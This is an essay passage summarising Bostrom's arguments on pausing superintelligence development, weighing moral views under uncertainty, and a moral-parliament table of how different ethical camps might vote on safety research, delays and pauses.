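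Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead for extra safety work, which needs no new law and ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks present leads are only a few months. A government can impose a longer pause, but with a greater danger that military projects will continue in secret. An international ban could stop development everywhere, but it would require close policing and might never end. He also considers a limited deal in which America and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

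The short pauses fit Bostrom's advice if they come late, once researchers have the dangerous system. Reducing the risk to 1 per cent before launch would take much more than a few months, unless safety work goes extraordinarily fast. If the risk started at 20 per cent and halved every year, this would take more than four years.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

Few people are certain which of these moral views is correct. One way to decide is to weight the value each view assigns by how likely we think that view is to be true. Suppose someone gives the total view a 10 per cent chance and the view that only the living count a 90 per cent chance. On the cautious estimate, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction is worth about 94 billion years of good life on the total view and 3.3 billion if only the living count. After weighting, about three-quarters of the value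 comes from the total view, which the person thinks is probably false, and on Sagan's estimate almost all of it does.

This method gives the most influence to whichever theory implies the largest stakes. It also assumes that the theories measure value on one scale, which is doubtful when one of them counts years and another forbids violating rights. In his reply to critics, Bostrom mentions an alternative, a moral parliament in which each view gets seats in proportion to how likely we think it is, and the delegates bargain. Delegates with a tenth of the seats can then win concessions on the issues that matter most to them, but they can't decide everything.

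The table shows how the delegates might vote on five measures. It assumes that superintelligence, if all goes well, would greatly lengthen people's lives.

| Measure | Those who count only the living | Total utilitarians | Defenders of rights, and contractualists | Those who put suffering first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that delays nothing | For | For | For | For, if it also lowers s-risks |
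| A pause of some months before launch, for tests | Usually for | For | For | Usually for |
| Decades of delay | Against, unless the risk is high | For, while the risk keeps falling | For, unless people consent to a launch | Divided |
| A refuge for a few thousand people | Against | For, if it would work | Little interest | Divided |
| Preventing a freely chosen childless extinction | Against | For | Against | Against |

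Almost all the delegates would vote for safety research and pre-launch tests. Medical research could make a longer delay easier to accept. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then harm existing people no more than waiting less than ten years would today. A delegate for the living could accept a long delay in return for a large budget for research on ageing, and a total utilitarian should be glad to fund that research.

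Without such a breakthrough, the delegates would disagree most when the risk was moderate. Suppose the chance that a launch kills everyone is 5 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. A total utilitarian who accepts Binder's model would wait about 16 years, until the chance was below 1 per cent. In expectation, waiting would save about 340 million of the people now alive, and it would protect everyone who might come later. But at the present rate, about a billion people would die in that time, and a successful launch at the start might have saved most of them.
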